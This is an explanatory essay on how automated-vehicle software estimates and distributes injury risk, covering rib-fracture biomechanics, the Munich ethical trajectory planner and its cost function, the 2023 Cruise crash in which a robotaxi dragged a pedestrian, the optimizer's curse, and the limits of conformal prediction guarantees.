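Nobody can see the thickness or material of a person's ribs from outside. The shape of the ribcage is also partly hidden, since age, sex, height and weight explain only about half of its variation, but shape had little influence on the risk of rib fracture. Differences in bone matter more, and age is only a rough guide to them. The strength of rib bone varied widely both among people in their late twenties and early thirties and among people of about 70.

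Studies also disagree about how much age and sex matter. In the bone strips, age had a strong effect and sex had none. In the 113 sled tests, Brumbelow found that women's odds of breaking six or more ribs were 6.6 times men's, with an interval from 1.9 to 23. Age had no significant effect at that threshold, though it did for higher numbers of fractures. Both results may be right, since tests on bone strips measure only the material, while tests on whole bodies also reflect the size and thickness of the ribs. But a planner that adjusted for age and sex would get quite different answers depending on which study it used.

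### Why an average body can give the wrong average

Biomechanics researchers use the term "generic modeling fallacy" for the assumption that a model of the average body predicts the average outcome. This assumption causes errors whenever risk does not rise in a straight line with load.

When an impact stretches a rib by 2% in the average 45-year-old body, the formula gives a 13% risk of fracture. If half of all 45-year-olds had sturdier ribs that stretched by only 1%, and half had thinner ribs that stretched by 3%, their risks would be close to zero and 58%. The average risk would then be 29%, more than twice the risk for the average body. In a harsher impact, with strains of 3% and 5% around an average of 4%, using the average body would overestimate the risk. The average body has an 88% risk, while the two groups have 58% and 97%, or 78% on average.

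Both errors make shifting risk look better than it is. Suppose a system could spare one person the harsh impact by exposing another to the mild one. The total risk falls by 75 percentage points (88 − 13) if calculated for the average body, but by 49 (78 − 29) if averaged over the two groups. Shifting the risk reduces the total either way, but using the average body overstates the benefit by about half, which matters if the system may act only when the benefit is large enough.

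In *Building Trust in HBM Injury Risk Predictions*, Larsson and Mishra (2025), engineers at the seatbelt and airbag maker Autoliv, describe a restraint that gives the average male model a 1% risk of breaking two or more ribs in a 30 km/h crash. They would trust that figure for tests on similar bodies, but they do not think everyone would have such a low risk.

### Intervals that miss the curve

Researchers usually publish an injury risk curve with a 95% confidence interval and judge the curve's quality by the interval's width. In *Uncertainty Evaluations for Risk Assessment in Impact Injuries*, Banerjee, Choi and colleagues (2020) tested how accurate such intervals are. They used 37 side-impact tests on donated bodies, 18 with injuries and 19 without, and fitted a curve to all 37 for each of 15 measurements, such as the force on the chest or the acceleration of the spine. They treated these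 curves as the truth. Then they drew 10,000 smaller samples of 10, 20 and 30 tests, computed a 95% interval from each, and measured how much of the 37-test curve lay inside it. The table gives the average share for the worst and best of the 15 measurements.

| Tests in the sample | Whole curve | Risks below 33% | Risks above 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74–90% | 69–87% | 71–90% |
| 20 | 78–96% | 63–95% | 81–95% |
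| 30 | 88–99.6% | 80–99% | 90–99.6% |

Most studies in this field use between 10 and 30 bodies. With 10 bodies, no measurement reached 95% coverage. Coverage also varied along the risk curve, and for the worst measurement it was lowest where the risk was low. A system that moves danger onto someone at low risk would rely on that part of the curve.

The true shortfall in coverage is probably larger, because the small samples came from the same 37 tests as the reference curve. With that overlap, a sound 95% interval should have contained the curve about 98% of the time with 10 tests and over 99% with 20 or 30, by the usual correction for sampling without replacement. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap may make the larger samples look better than they are. Even an interval with perfect coverage would describe only the average risk at a given load, not the risk to a particular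 person with thin ribs.

### A head-injury threshold for older people

Age may also affect the risk of head injury. The standard measure, the head injury criterion, combines how hard the head accelerates in a blow with how long the acceleration lasts. In *The Head AIS 4+ Injury Thresholds for the Elderly Vulnerable Road User*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2021) used video to reconstruct 30 accidents whose victims were pedestrians, cyclists and riders of electric two-wheelers, all aged 60 or over. The victims' risk of a severe head injury (grade 4 or above) reached 50% at a criterion value of 1,082, about a quarter below the 1,440 on an earlier American curve. On the new curve, a value of 1,440 corresponds to a risk of about 70%.

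A lower threshold is plausible because the brain shrinks with age and has more room to move inside the skull, which makes veins more likely to tear. The size of the difference is much less certain. Twenty of the 30 people had severe head injuries and 21 died. As with the older pedestrian curves, a sample with too many severe cases shifts the whole curve towards lower values. If severe cases were 2.3 times as likely as milder ones to enter the sample, that alone would explain the entire gap. Such oversampling could easily have happened, because the team needed detailed injury reports and got some cases from a forensic institute. The curve also gives a risk of about 8% at a criterion value of zero, meaning no blow at all.

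### How far the models have improved

Developers of body models can fairly say that their tools are getting better. In *Assessing Injury Prediction with Human Body Models*, Pipkorn, Niranjan Poojary and colleagues (2026) compared a recent version of the SAFER model with tests on 90 donated bodies. The model ranked the bodies well by risk of two or more broken ribs, with an AUC of 0.90 in frontal tests and 0.84 in side and oblique tests.

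The model's probabilities were less impressive. Their Brier score was 0.14 in the frontal tests and 0.20 in the side and oblique tests. In the side and oblique tests, 22 of the 47 bodies had two or more broken ribs, so giving every body the same 47% probability would have scored 0.25. The model's error was only about a fifth lower than that. Pipkorn and colleagues work at Volvo Cars, Autoliv and Chalmers University, where much of the model's development took place, so a test by outsiders would be useful.

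Evidence from real crashes is thinner. Larsson and Mishra report reconstructions of seven crashes, and the occupant broke ribs in two of them. The model gave those two the highest risks, but its estimates were high overall. In their 2021 paper, Larsson and colleagues found the same tendency in 1,000 simulated frontal crashes. For a 30-year-old, the risk of two or more broken ribs reached 50% at a change of speed of 69 km/h in the model and 98 km/h in American crash records. For a 70-year-old, the figures were 48 and 65 km/h. The true speeds may lie between the model's and the records', because hospital scans miss many fractures.

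If the model overestimates everybody's risk, some of the error cancels when a system compares two occupants. But the model can underestimate the risk for the frailest people. Larsson and Mishra describe a 35 km/h test on the bodies of three men aged 68 to 93, who each sustained 10 to 13 rib fractures. The model had predicted a 19% chance of two or more. Larsson reshaped the model to match the age, sex, height and weight of each of 22 test subjects and still underestimated the risk for the most vulnerable. When a system compares a robust person with a frail one, the model could overestimate the robust person's risk and underestimate the frail person's, and the two errors would add up.

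Better models of ageing bone may narrow this gap. Corrales, Bolte and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and predicting the increased thorax injury in aged females*, simulated side impacts on two small women, aged 26 and 86. Their chests compressed by similar amounts, but the older woman had 7 more rib fractures in the slower impact and 11 more in the faster one, mostly because her bone was weaker. A dummy that measured only chest compression would not have detected this difference.

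For people outside the car, the models cover fewer kinds of body. Leo, Fredriksson and colleagues (2023) simulated cars hitting one average man and one average woman in *Holistic pedestrian safety assessment for average males and females*. The man had a higher risk of a skull fracture and of breaking more than three ribs, while the woman had a higher risk of breaking the top of the thigh bone. A planner would have to decide how bad each injury is to determine which of the two was in more danger.

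## The Munich planner that divides risk among road users

An injury curve gives the harm that one crash would do to one person. To plan a route through traffic, a car needs such a figure for everyone nearby and for every path it could take, several times a second. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have built a planner that calculates these figures and then divides the risk by explicit moral principles. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) presented it in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* as the first planner to follow the advice of the European Commission's expert group and to work in any traffic situation. The fullest account is Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

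The planner first combines several sideways shifts with several changes of speed to generate a set of trajectories, each of which sets the car's path and speed for the next two seconds. It estimates the risk to every road user on each trajectory, then sorts the trajectories into four classes, from worst to best: physically impossible, leading to a collision, too risky, and valid. It picks the best-scoring trajectory from the best non-empty class, follows it for a tenth of a second, and starts again.

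### From a motion forecast to a risk

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The planner estimates that probability using a neural network that forecasts where other road users will go. The network uses the map and up to two seconds of past movement to predict a road user's most likely position at each tenth of a second ahead, with a two-dimensional normal distribution around it. The collision probability is the share of that distribution that overlaps the car's planned position, after an allowance for the other vehicle's shape.

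This covers only uncertainty about how others will move, not the chance that the car has misjudged its own position or failed to detect somebody. Geisslinger also points out that the distribution spreads beyond the edge of the road, to places where the other vehicle cannot be, so the calculated probability of a collision on the road is too low.

The harm estimate starts from the change of speed that each party undergoes. Take road users A and B with masses $m$ and speeds $v$, whose directions differ by an angle $\alpha$. The speed $w$ at which they meet follows from

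$$w^2=v_A^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha+v_B^2$$

and A's change of speed is $w$ multiplied by B's share of the combined mass:

$$\Delta v_A=w\,\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

If a 1,500 kg car at 60 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist doing 20 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by 38 km/h and the car's by 2. A logistic formula turns the change into a probability of a MAIS 3+ injury:

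$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The team fitted the coefficients to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The term $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. In the raw records, a hit on the driver's side looked worse than one on the passenger's side, but only because the driver's seat is occupied more often, so the team gave both sides the same value.

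Since the records come from police reports, this formula may have the same flaw as the older pedestrian curves. If minor collisions with pedestrians go unreported more often than minor collisions between cars, the formula overstates the harm to pedestrians relative to car occupants.

Probability and harm both change along a trajectory. The planner keeps the highest value of their product for each person $i$ on trajectory $u$:

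$$R_i(u)=\max_t\; p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t)$$

### What makes a trajectory expensive

The car may use a trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if no trajectory stays within that limit. When choosing among trajectories within the limit, the planner weighs risk against comfort and progress, but if there are none, it considers only risk. In one simulated example, a limit of 1 in 10 million kept the car behind a slow scooter that it would otherwise have overtaken despite heavy oncoming traffic.

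For $n$ road users, four terms make up the cost of risk:

$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert$$

$$J_M=\left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma} \qquad J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i$$

$J_B$ is the average risk, so minimising it minimises the total. $J_E$ is the average gap between two people's risks and stands for equality. $J_M$ stands for the worst-off: it is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, and the exponent $\gamma$ brings it down to the same scale as the risks. $J_R$ lowers the weight of people who are responsible for the danger, such as a cyclist who rides through a red light. The share of responsibility $r_i$ runs from 0 up to, but not including, 1. In the dissertation the whole cost is

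$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-\frac{w_B}{n}J_R$$

The preprint, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, omits the $1/n$ in the last term. Because $J_B$ is an average and $J_R$ is then a plain sum, the two terms together multiply a person's risk by $w_B(1/n-r_i)$, which is negative for anyone whose share of responsibility exceeds $1/n$. With three road users, one of them a cyclist who is 60% responsible, these terms would favor trajectories that put the cyclist at more risk. According to the preprint, its choice of weight prevents this. The dissertation describes the danger and adds the divisor, which changes the multiplier to $w_B(1-r_i)/n$, which is always positive. The simulations left responsibility out, so they were unaffected.

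Otherwise the preprint and the journal article match on the main points, including the five principles (the four cost terms and the risk limit) and the number of test scenarios. The journal article adds a measurement of computing time and a comparison of the trajectories that the planner selects under the different principles.

### Two ways past a cyclist

Suppose the car is passing a cyclist on a country road when another car comes round the bend, and it is too late to drop back. The planner can keep the car close to the cyclist or steer it wide, towards the oncoming car. Each vehicle carries one person. The harm is 0.20 for the cyclist if the car hits them, and 0.25 for the person in each car in a head-on crash. The example ignores the slight harm to the car's own occupant from hitting the bicycle. The table gives risks and costs in parts per thousand, with $\gamma=4$ and nobody responsible.

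| | Keep close | Swing wide |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 2% × 0.20 = 4.0 | 0.4% × 0.20 = 0.8 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 0.4% × 0.25 = 1.0 |
| Own occupant's risk | 0 | 0.4% × 0.25 = 1.0 |
| Total-risk term, $J_B$ | 1.33 | 0.93 |
| Equality term, $J_E$ | 2.67 | 0.13 |
| Worst-off term, $J_M$ | 1.60 | 3.91 |
| Cost with equal weights | 1.87 | **1.66** |
| Cost with survey weights | **1.59** | 1.88 |

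Swinging wide shifts risk from the cyclist to the two drivers. It lowers the total risk and spreads it more evenly, but it also makes a head-on crash possible, which counts heavily in the worst-off term. In the preprint, all the principles had equal weight, so the planner would swing wide. For the dissertation, Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey in which 247 people, mostly men in their twenties and mostly German, answered nine questions about how to divide risk. The average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. With those weights, the car would keep close to the cyclist. If $\gamma$ were 5 instead of 4, it would swing wide again.

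An error in one harm estimate can also change the planner's choice. If this cyclist is frail and the true harm is 0.30, swinging wide scores better under the survey weights, at 3.42 against 4.38 (lower is better). A planner that used 0.20 would leave the cyclist with a risk of 6 in 1,000 to spare two drivers a risk of 1 in 1,000 each.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

The team tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Some came from recordings of real roads, and researchers wrote others by hand to be dangerous. The team compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which had no term for risk. Geisslinger later repeated the test with the survey weights and ran each principle alone. The table adds up the harm from all the simulated crashes. Harm is a probability of serious injury, so a total of 15 means about 15 serious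 injuries if the formula is right.

| Planner | Car's own occupants | People in other vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

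Most of the benefit came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner nearly halved the harm caused by the standard one, including harm to other people, because a car that avoids a crash to protect itself also protects anyone it would have hit.

Harm to pedestrians and cyclists was 1.91 lower with the combined planner than with the selfish one. Harm to the car's own occupants was 0.51 higher, and harm to people in other vehicles was 1.07 higher. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as a shift of risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car itself, but most of the added harm fell on people in other vehicles, who had not chosen to ride in an automated car. Total harm fell by only 0.33, less than one serious injury in 2,000 scenarios, and a few crashes could account for any of these differences.

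Total harm depended more on whether the planner had a limit on risk than on whether it was the selfish or the combined planner. When Geisslinger added a maximum acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 to the combined planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, and its division among the groups hardly changed. A stricter limit of 1 in a million gave a higher total, 12.73, perhaps because the other vehicles followed fixed paths and would not brake for a car that slowed down or stopped.

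The estimated risks did not match the simulated harm very well. Judged by the 100 highest estimates in each group, the car's own occupants were the safest and pedestrians and cyclists were in the most danger, but in the simulated crashes the car's occupants suffered the most harm. The average estimated risk to the car was 49% higher with the combined planner than with the selfish one, but the harm to its occupants was only 6% higher.

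According to the preprint, inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes are to blame. A more specific reason, given in the dissertation, is that the automated car could hit walls and road edges as well as other road users, while the others followed fixed paths and could not hit walls or road edges. That explains why harm to the car was so high relative to harm to the others, but it also means that a comparison of who bears the harm depends partly on how the simulator works.

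### Age, sex and the law

The harm formula leaves out age and sex mainly because German and European rules forbid using personal characteristics to decide whom to endanger. It also leaves them out for practical reasons, because a car cannot detect how many people are in another vehicle or where they sit, and the formula has to run for every possible collision on every trajectory. Leaving out age can reverse which choice looks safer, as the example of the two pedestrians showed.

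In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The ninth, on unavoidable accidents, forbids any distinction by personal features, including age, sex and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, and those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people. However, it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. According to Geisslinger, the commission accepted balancing risks because nobody yet knows who the victim will be, but only if the programming lowers every road user's risk to the same extent.

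Geisslinger considers that condition met, but whether it is depends on which planner is taken as the default. Compared with the standard planner, the combined planner reduced harm in every group, but not to the same extent. Harm fell by 23% for the car's own occupants and by 81% for pedestrians and cyclists. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner made two of the three groups worse off.

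Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made part of this a legal requirement. A car must have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above other interests. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The European Union's 2022 approval rules contain the same ban. Under those rules, a car also must not put the lives of people inside it above those of people outside, and it should take road users' vulnerability into account.

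The European Commission's expert group had asked for something similar in its non-binding recommendations of 2020. It wanted designers to redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users and to handle dilemmas through shared principles for distributing risk. A planner can give extra weight to a cyclist's safety under these recommendations, and arguably should.

An 80-year-old pedestrian is more vulnerable than a 30-year-old, so the requirement to consider vulnerability conflicts with the ban on using personal characteristics. The Munich planner reconciles the two by judging vulnerability only by how people travel, so it distinguishes pedestrians from drivers but treats all pedestrians as equally vulnerable.

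That goes further than the wording of the bans, which concern unavoidable accidents. On an open road, a car can give an elderly pedestrian more room without endangering anybody else. But the Munich planner deliberately uses the same harm formula for dilemmas and ordinary driving, so a restriction written for rare emergencies applies to every manoeuvre.

### The optimizer's curse

A planner that picks the lowest of many noisy risk estimates will tend to pick one that is too low. An estimate can be low because the risk is low or because the error made it too low, and picking the lowest selects for both. Smith and Winkler described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis.

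Suppose 100 trajectories are equally risky and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The lowest estimate will be about $2.5\sigma$ below the true risk on average. If the true risk is 10 in 1,000 and $\sigma$ is 2 in 1,000, the trajectory with the lowest estimate will appear to have a risk of about 5 in 1,000. Choosing it doesn't increase the risk, because the other trajectories are no safer. But if the maximum acceptable risk were 6 in 1,000, every trajectory should be rejected, and at least one would pass about 90% of the time.

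The underestimate grows slowly with the number of trajectories, from $0.56\sigma$ for two to $2.0\sigma$ for 25 and $2.8\sigma$ for 250. Geisslinger timed the Munich planner with 25 to 250 trajectories.

Correlated errors reduce the effect considerably. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average underestimate with 100 trajectories is

$$2.5\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

which is $0.8\sigma$ at a correlation of 0.9 and $0.25\sigma$ at 0.99. The Munich planner's errors are probably highly correlated between neighbouring trajectories, because it uses the same forecast of the same cyclist for all of them. If that forecast is wrong, all the estimates are wrong together, and choosing among them adds little further error. Frequent replanning also helps, since new measurements can correct a mistake before the car has driven most of the trajectory.

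Two trajectories are less likely to share the same errors when one passes close to a cyclist and the other close to an oncoming car. A hundred trajectories that fall into two such groups behave more like two options than a hundred, so the underestimate is smaller. But the underestimate now affects who bears the risk, because the planner will tend to steer towards the person whose danger it has underestimated.

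The curse comes from noise in the estimates, such as a misjudged speed or a poor forecast. Ignoring frailty leads to wrong choices about individuals, but it doesn't make the risk estimates for the chosen trajectories too low on average. If the harm formula is right for the average cyclist, it gives frail and sturdy cyclists the same figure, so choosing the lowest figure cannot favour trajectories that endanger the frail ones.

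Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with a stronger correction for noisier estimates. Suppose the risks of comparable trajectories average 3 in 1,000, with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.5 becomes 2.2 after the correction, while an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 2 becomes 2.7. The first trajectory is therefore the better choice, even though the second had the lower original estimate. The Munich cost function uses the estimated risks without this correction.

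### Objections to the principles

Later in 2023, Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the Munich planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some of its principles out of context, and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

The principles do conflict, as the example of the cyclist shows, but that is not necessarily a flaw. Geisslinger combined them because each gives unattractive answers on its own. Under equality alone, for instance, certain and severe harm to two people would be better than a small risk to just one of them. Once the principles are combined, though, the weights determine the outcome in hard cases. Geisslinger concedes that averaging the survey answers yields a compromise, not a consensus.

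The charge about context is harder to answer, at least for the worst-off principle. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that principle for the basic institutions of a society, where the worst-off are the people with the poorest prospects in life. In the planner, the worst-off person is whoever would be hurt most in the worst possible crash, however unlikely that crash is. When the planner used only this principle in simulations, it caused almost as much harm as when it ignored risk altogether, and more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did.

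The dissertation answers criticism of this kind by presenting the planner as a first suggestion, which should improve on existing software even if it isn't right in every case. This is a fair defence of the planner as a whole, but a weaker defence of the worst-off term, because the planner that minimised only total risk did slightly less harm overall than the combined one and only slightly more to pedestrians and cyclists.

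### Risk from the other side

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the automated car. A driver with the car in a blind spot has less information about where it will go, and they argue that the resulting uncertainty is part of the driver's risk. Their planner therefore computes two costs, one for the risk to the car based on the car's information and one for the risk to others based on the information they would have, and minimises the average of the two.

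In the simulations described earlier, this collective planner raised the car's risk cost by 7% to 9% and cut everyone else's by 8% to 22%. The percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the net gain. The collective planner's combined cost was the same as the selfish planner's or lower. A third version, which minimised only the risk to others, did worst. It put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

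These costs measure injury less directly than the Munich figures do. Each adds up the expected severity of a collision over the planned trajectory. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the method, measures severity by kinetic energy in its worked example, which takes no account of whether a person is robust or frail.

The researchers also had to set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car, because good models of this barely exist. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when this uncertainty was set low, but waited for a larger gap when it was set to moderate or high. Real drivers who know where a car is going can make room for it. The simulated drivers could not react, so the test cannot show whether merging into the narrow gap was safer for them.

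None of these tests compared a planner's estimates with injuries to real people. The Munich harm formula is based on real crashes, but the simulations used the same formula to calculate harm, so the totals would look just as convincing if the formula were wrong. In 2023 the university announced plans to try the software on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR (TUM, 2023). The dissertation reports no tests in a real vehicle.

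Recorded traffic is closer to real conditions. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used the Munich approach to risk in a planner that learns by trial and error, and trained and tested it on recordings of real vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. But a recording cannot show how badly someone would have been hurt in a collision that never happened.

Researchers could already run an easier check, because the Munich code is public. They could replace the harm formula with one that includes age, run the same 2,000 scenarios, and count how often the planner chooses a different trajectory. This would not show which formula is right. A full run takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor, according to the instructions in TUMFTM's code repository, *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*.

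## The Cruise crash of 2023 and the limits of uncertainty estimates

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. Its software ranked collisions by how likely they were to injure someone and chose how to stop accordingly, so what happened to the woman depended on a rough estimate of harm. Most of the details come from a report by Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version with California regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reviews the same evidence and is more critical of the car.

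### The crash, second by second

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both set off across the junction. On the far side, a woman was crossing against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
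|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Its software detects a mismatch between the wheels and orders a stop |
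| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that an ordinary driver would probably have hit her too, because avoiding her would have required braking the instant she landed. Koopman argues that there were earlier signs of danger. The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The software then predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but the planner checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path.

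The worst error came after the impact. To work out which side of the car had made contact, the software used the last tracked position of the object it had hit. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar (laser) sensors picked up only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the software recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the spot as a valid place to stop and the car drove on. It stopped after 20 feet only because the woman's body made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Without that, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

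The software had the woman's location wrong. Recognising her as a person would not have helped, because after a collision the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a pedestrian.

Exponent's report only partly answers whether the software had learned this classification from data or followed rules that engineers wrote. The part that predicted other road users' paths was a deep-learning model. The part that detected collisions compared sensor readings with a varying threshold, then used the type of object and the side of the impact to assign a severity level. That sounds like a set of rules, but the public version is partly redacted and doesn't state whether any of this step was learned. The readable passages also don't describe any estimate of the chance that the software had identified the wrong side.

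### When pulling over is the right choice

A car stopped in a traffic lane endangers people in other vehicles, who may run into it. Pulling over removes that danger but increases the danger to anyone trapped under the car. Pulling over therefore shifts risk, and the default is to stay put.

NHTSA concluded in 2024 that the danger of a stopped car depends heavily on its location and how easily other drivers can see it. The agency was closing an investigation into Cruise cars that braked hard or stopped in traffic, and none of the stranded cars it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have had another motive for moving its cars out of the way, since the company had faced intense criticism for blocking streets.

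Let $p$ be the chance that somebody is trapped, $d$ the chance that dragging a trapped person causes serious injury, and $s$ the risk of serious injury to others if the car stays where it is. If the injuries are equally bad, pulling over reduces expected harm only if

$$p\,d<s.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $s$ is 1 in 10,000 and that dragging someone would almost certainly injure them, so $d$ is close to 1. Pulling over is then right only if the chance that someone is trapped is below about 1 in 10,000.

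To be 95% confident that the chance of a collision trapping somebody is no higher than 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 comparable collisions with nobody trapped. If the chance is $p$, the probability of seeing $n$ such collisions in a row is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, this falls to 5% after about 30,000 collisions. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of cases needed is about $3/p$. If one of the collisions did trap somebody, the company would need about 47,000 in total.

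Cruise had far fewer. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation into the company's cars and pedestrians, lists five collisions with a pedestrian among 2,759 reports. Even if none of the five had left anyone under the car, the 95% upper limit on the chance that such a collision would trap someone would have been 45%.

Simulation can partly make up for the shortage of real crashes. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and issued an update that would have kept the car still in this crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates, from past driving data and simulations, that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The threshold, however, applies to the chance per pullover rather than per mile. For that chance to be below 1 in 10,000, the cars would have to pull over after a collision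 at least once every 1,000 to 10,000 miles. Many motorists drive 10,000 miles in a year, and few of them crash every year. With these illustrative numbers, the old policy failed the test unless the cars collided with things remarkably often or the risk from a stopped car was much higher than 1 in 10,000.

The review took about three weeks, and Cruise could presumably have done something like it before the crash. But an average over all collisions would still have been wrong for this one, because the car had been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away, another vehicle had hit her, and the car had then lost track of her. Suppose that one collision in 10,000 traps somebody, and that the software loses track of a nearby pedestrian just before half of those collisions but before only 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Losing track of a pedestrian then raises the chance that the collision traps somebody to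 about 5%, 500 times the threshold.

The car's third option was to wait. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving, and one of them later described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet. Koopman thinks a brief wait for their help would have been justified even with public pressure to keep traffic moving. The low risk of a short wait supports his view. If the 1 in 10,000 risk of standing in the lane builds up evenly over ten minutes, waiting ten seconds adds a risk of only 1 in 600,000.

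### What a conformal guarantee covers

Software that estimated its own uncertainty might have reported that the impact could have been frontal. Split conformal prediction is a popular way to produce such estimates. It puts a range around any model's predictions and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. For example, it works as follows when a model predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second.

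1. Fit a forecasting model to one part of the past data.
2. Use the model on 99 other recorded pedestrians, and measure how far each forecast missed.
3. Sort the 99 misses from smallest to largest and take the 90th, which might be 1.2 metres.
4. For a new pedestrian, draw a circle of 1.2 metres around the forecast.

The circle will contain the pedestrian at least 90% of the time. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. The argument doesn't require a good model, because a bad one simply produces a bigger circle. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the method takes the miss ranked

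$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

For a choice between categories, the method returns a set of labels instead of a circle. A cautious car could pull over only if the set for its collision left out "frontal". With an allowed miss rate of 1 in 10,000, however, $k$ is larger than $n$ when there are fewer than 9,999 calibration collisions, so the set always contains every label. Even with 9,999, there is a 37% chance that the resulting cutoff has a true miss rate above 1 in 10,000. Although conformal prediction makes good use of data, getting that chance down to 5% still takes about 30,000 recorded collisions, the same number as before.

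### Coverage on average and coverage for each person

The guarantee also holds only on average. If a method covers 93% of cases for 19 people in 20 but only 33% for the other one, its overall coverage is still the promised 90%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

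Patients would presumably prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. When people differ on continuous measurements such as weight, the past data almost never include anyone with the new patient's exact values. Data from similar patients help only if we assume that similar people have similar outcomes. Without that assumption, the new patient's outcome could differ from theirs by any amount, so a range that meets the guarantee for everyone has to be infinitely wide.

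Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, coverage within every group that makes up at least a stated share of the population. A crude way to meet it is to make everyone's range wide enough that the method misses only 0.5% of all cases. Even if every miss falls on the same twentieth of the population, that twentieth still has 90% coverage. They proved that, without assumptions, no method can do essentially better than this.

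For outcomes such as injury, which either happen or don't, the limits are tighter still. A conformal set for someone with a 20% risk of injury will often contain both "injured" and "not injured", which is true but useless. It would be more helpful to have a range for the probability itself. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, showed how wide such a range has to be if it makes no assumptions and has to cover the true probabilities of 95% of people. Suppose everybody's true risk is $t$ and the allowed miss rate is $\alpha$. The average width is then at least

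$$\frac{t}{2\alpha}\ \text{ if } t\le\alpha,\qquad 1-\frac{\alpha}{2t}\ \text{ if } \alpha<t\le\tfrac12.$$

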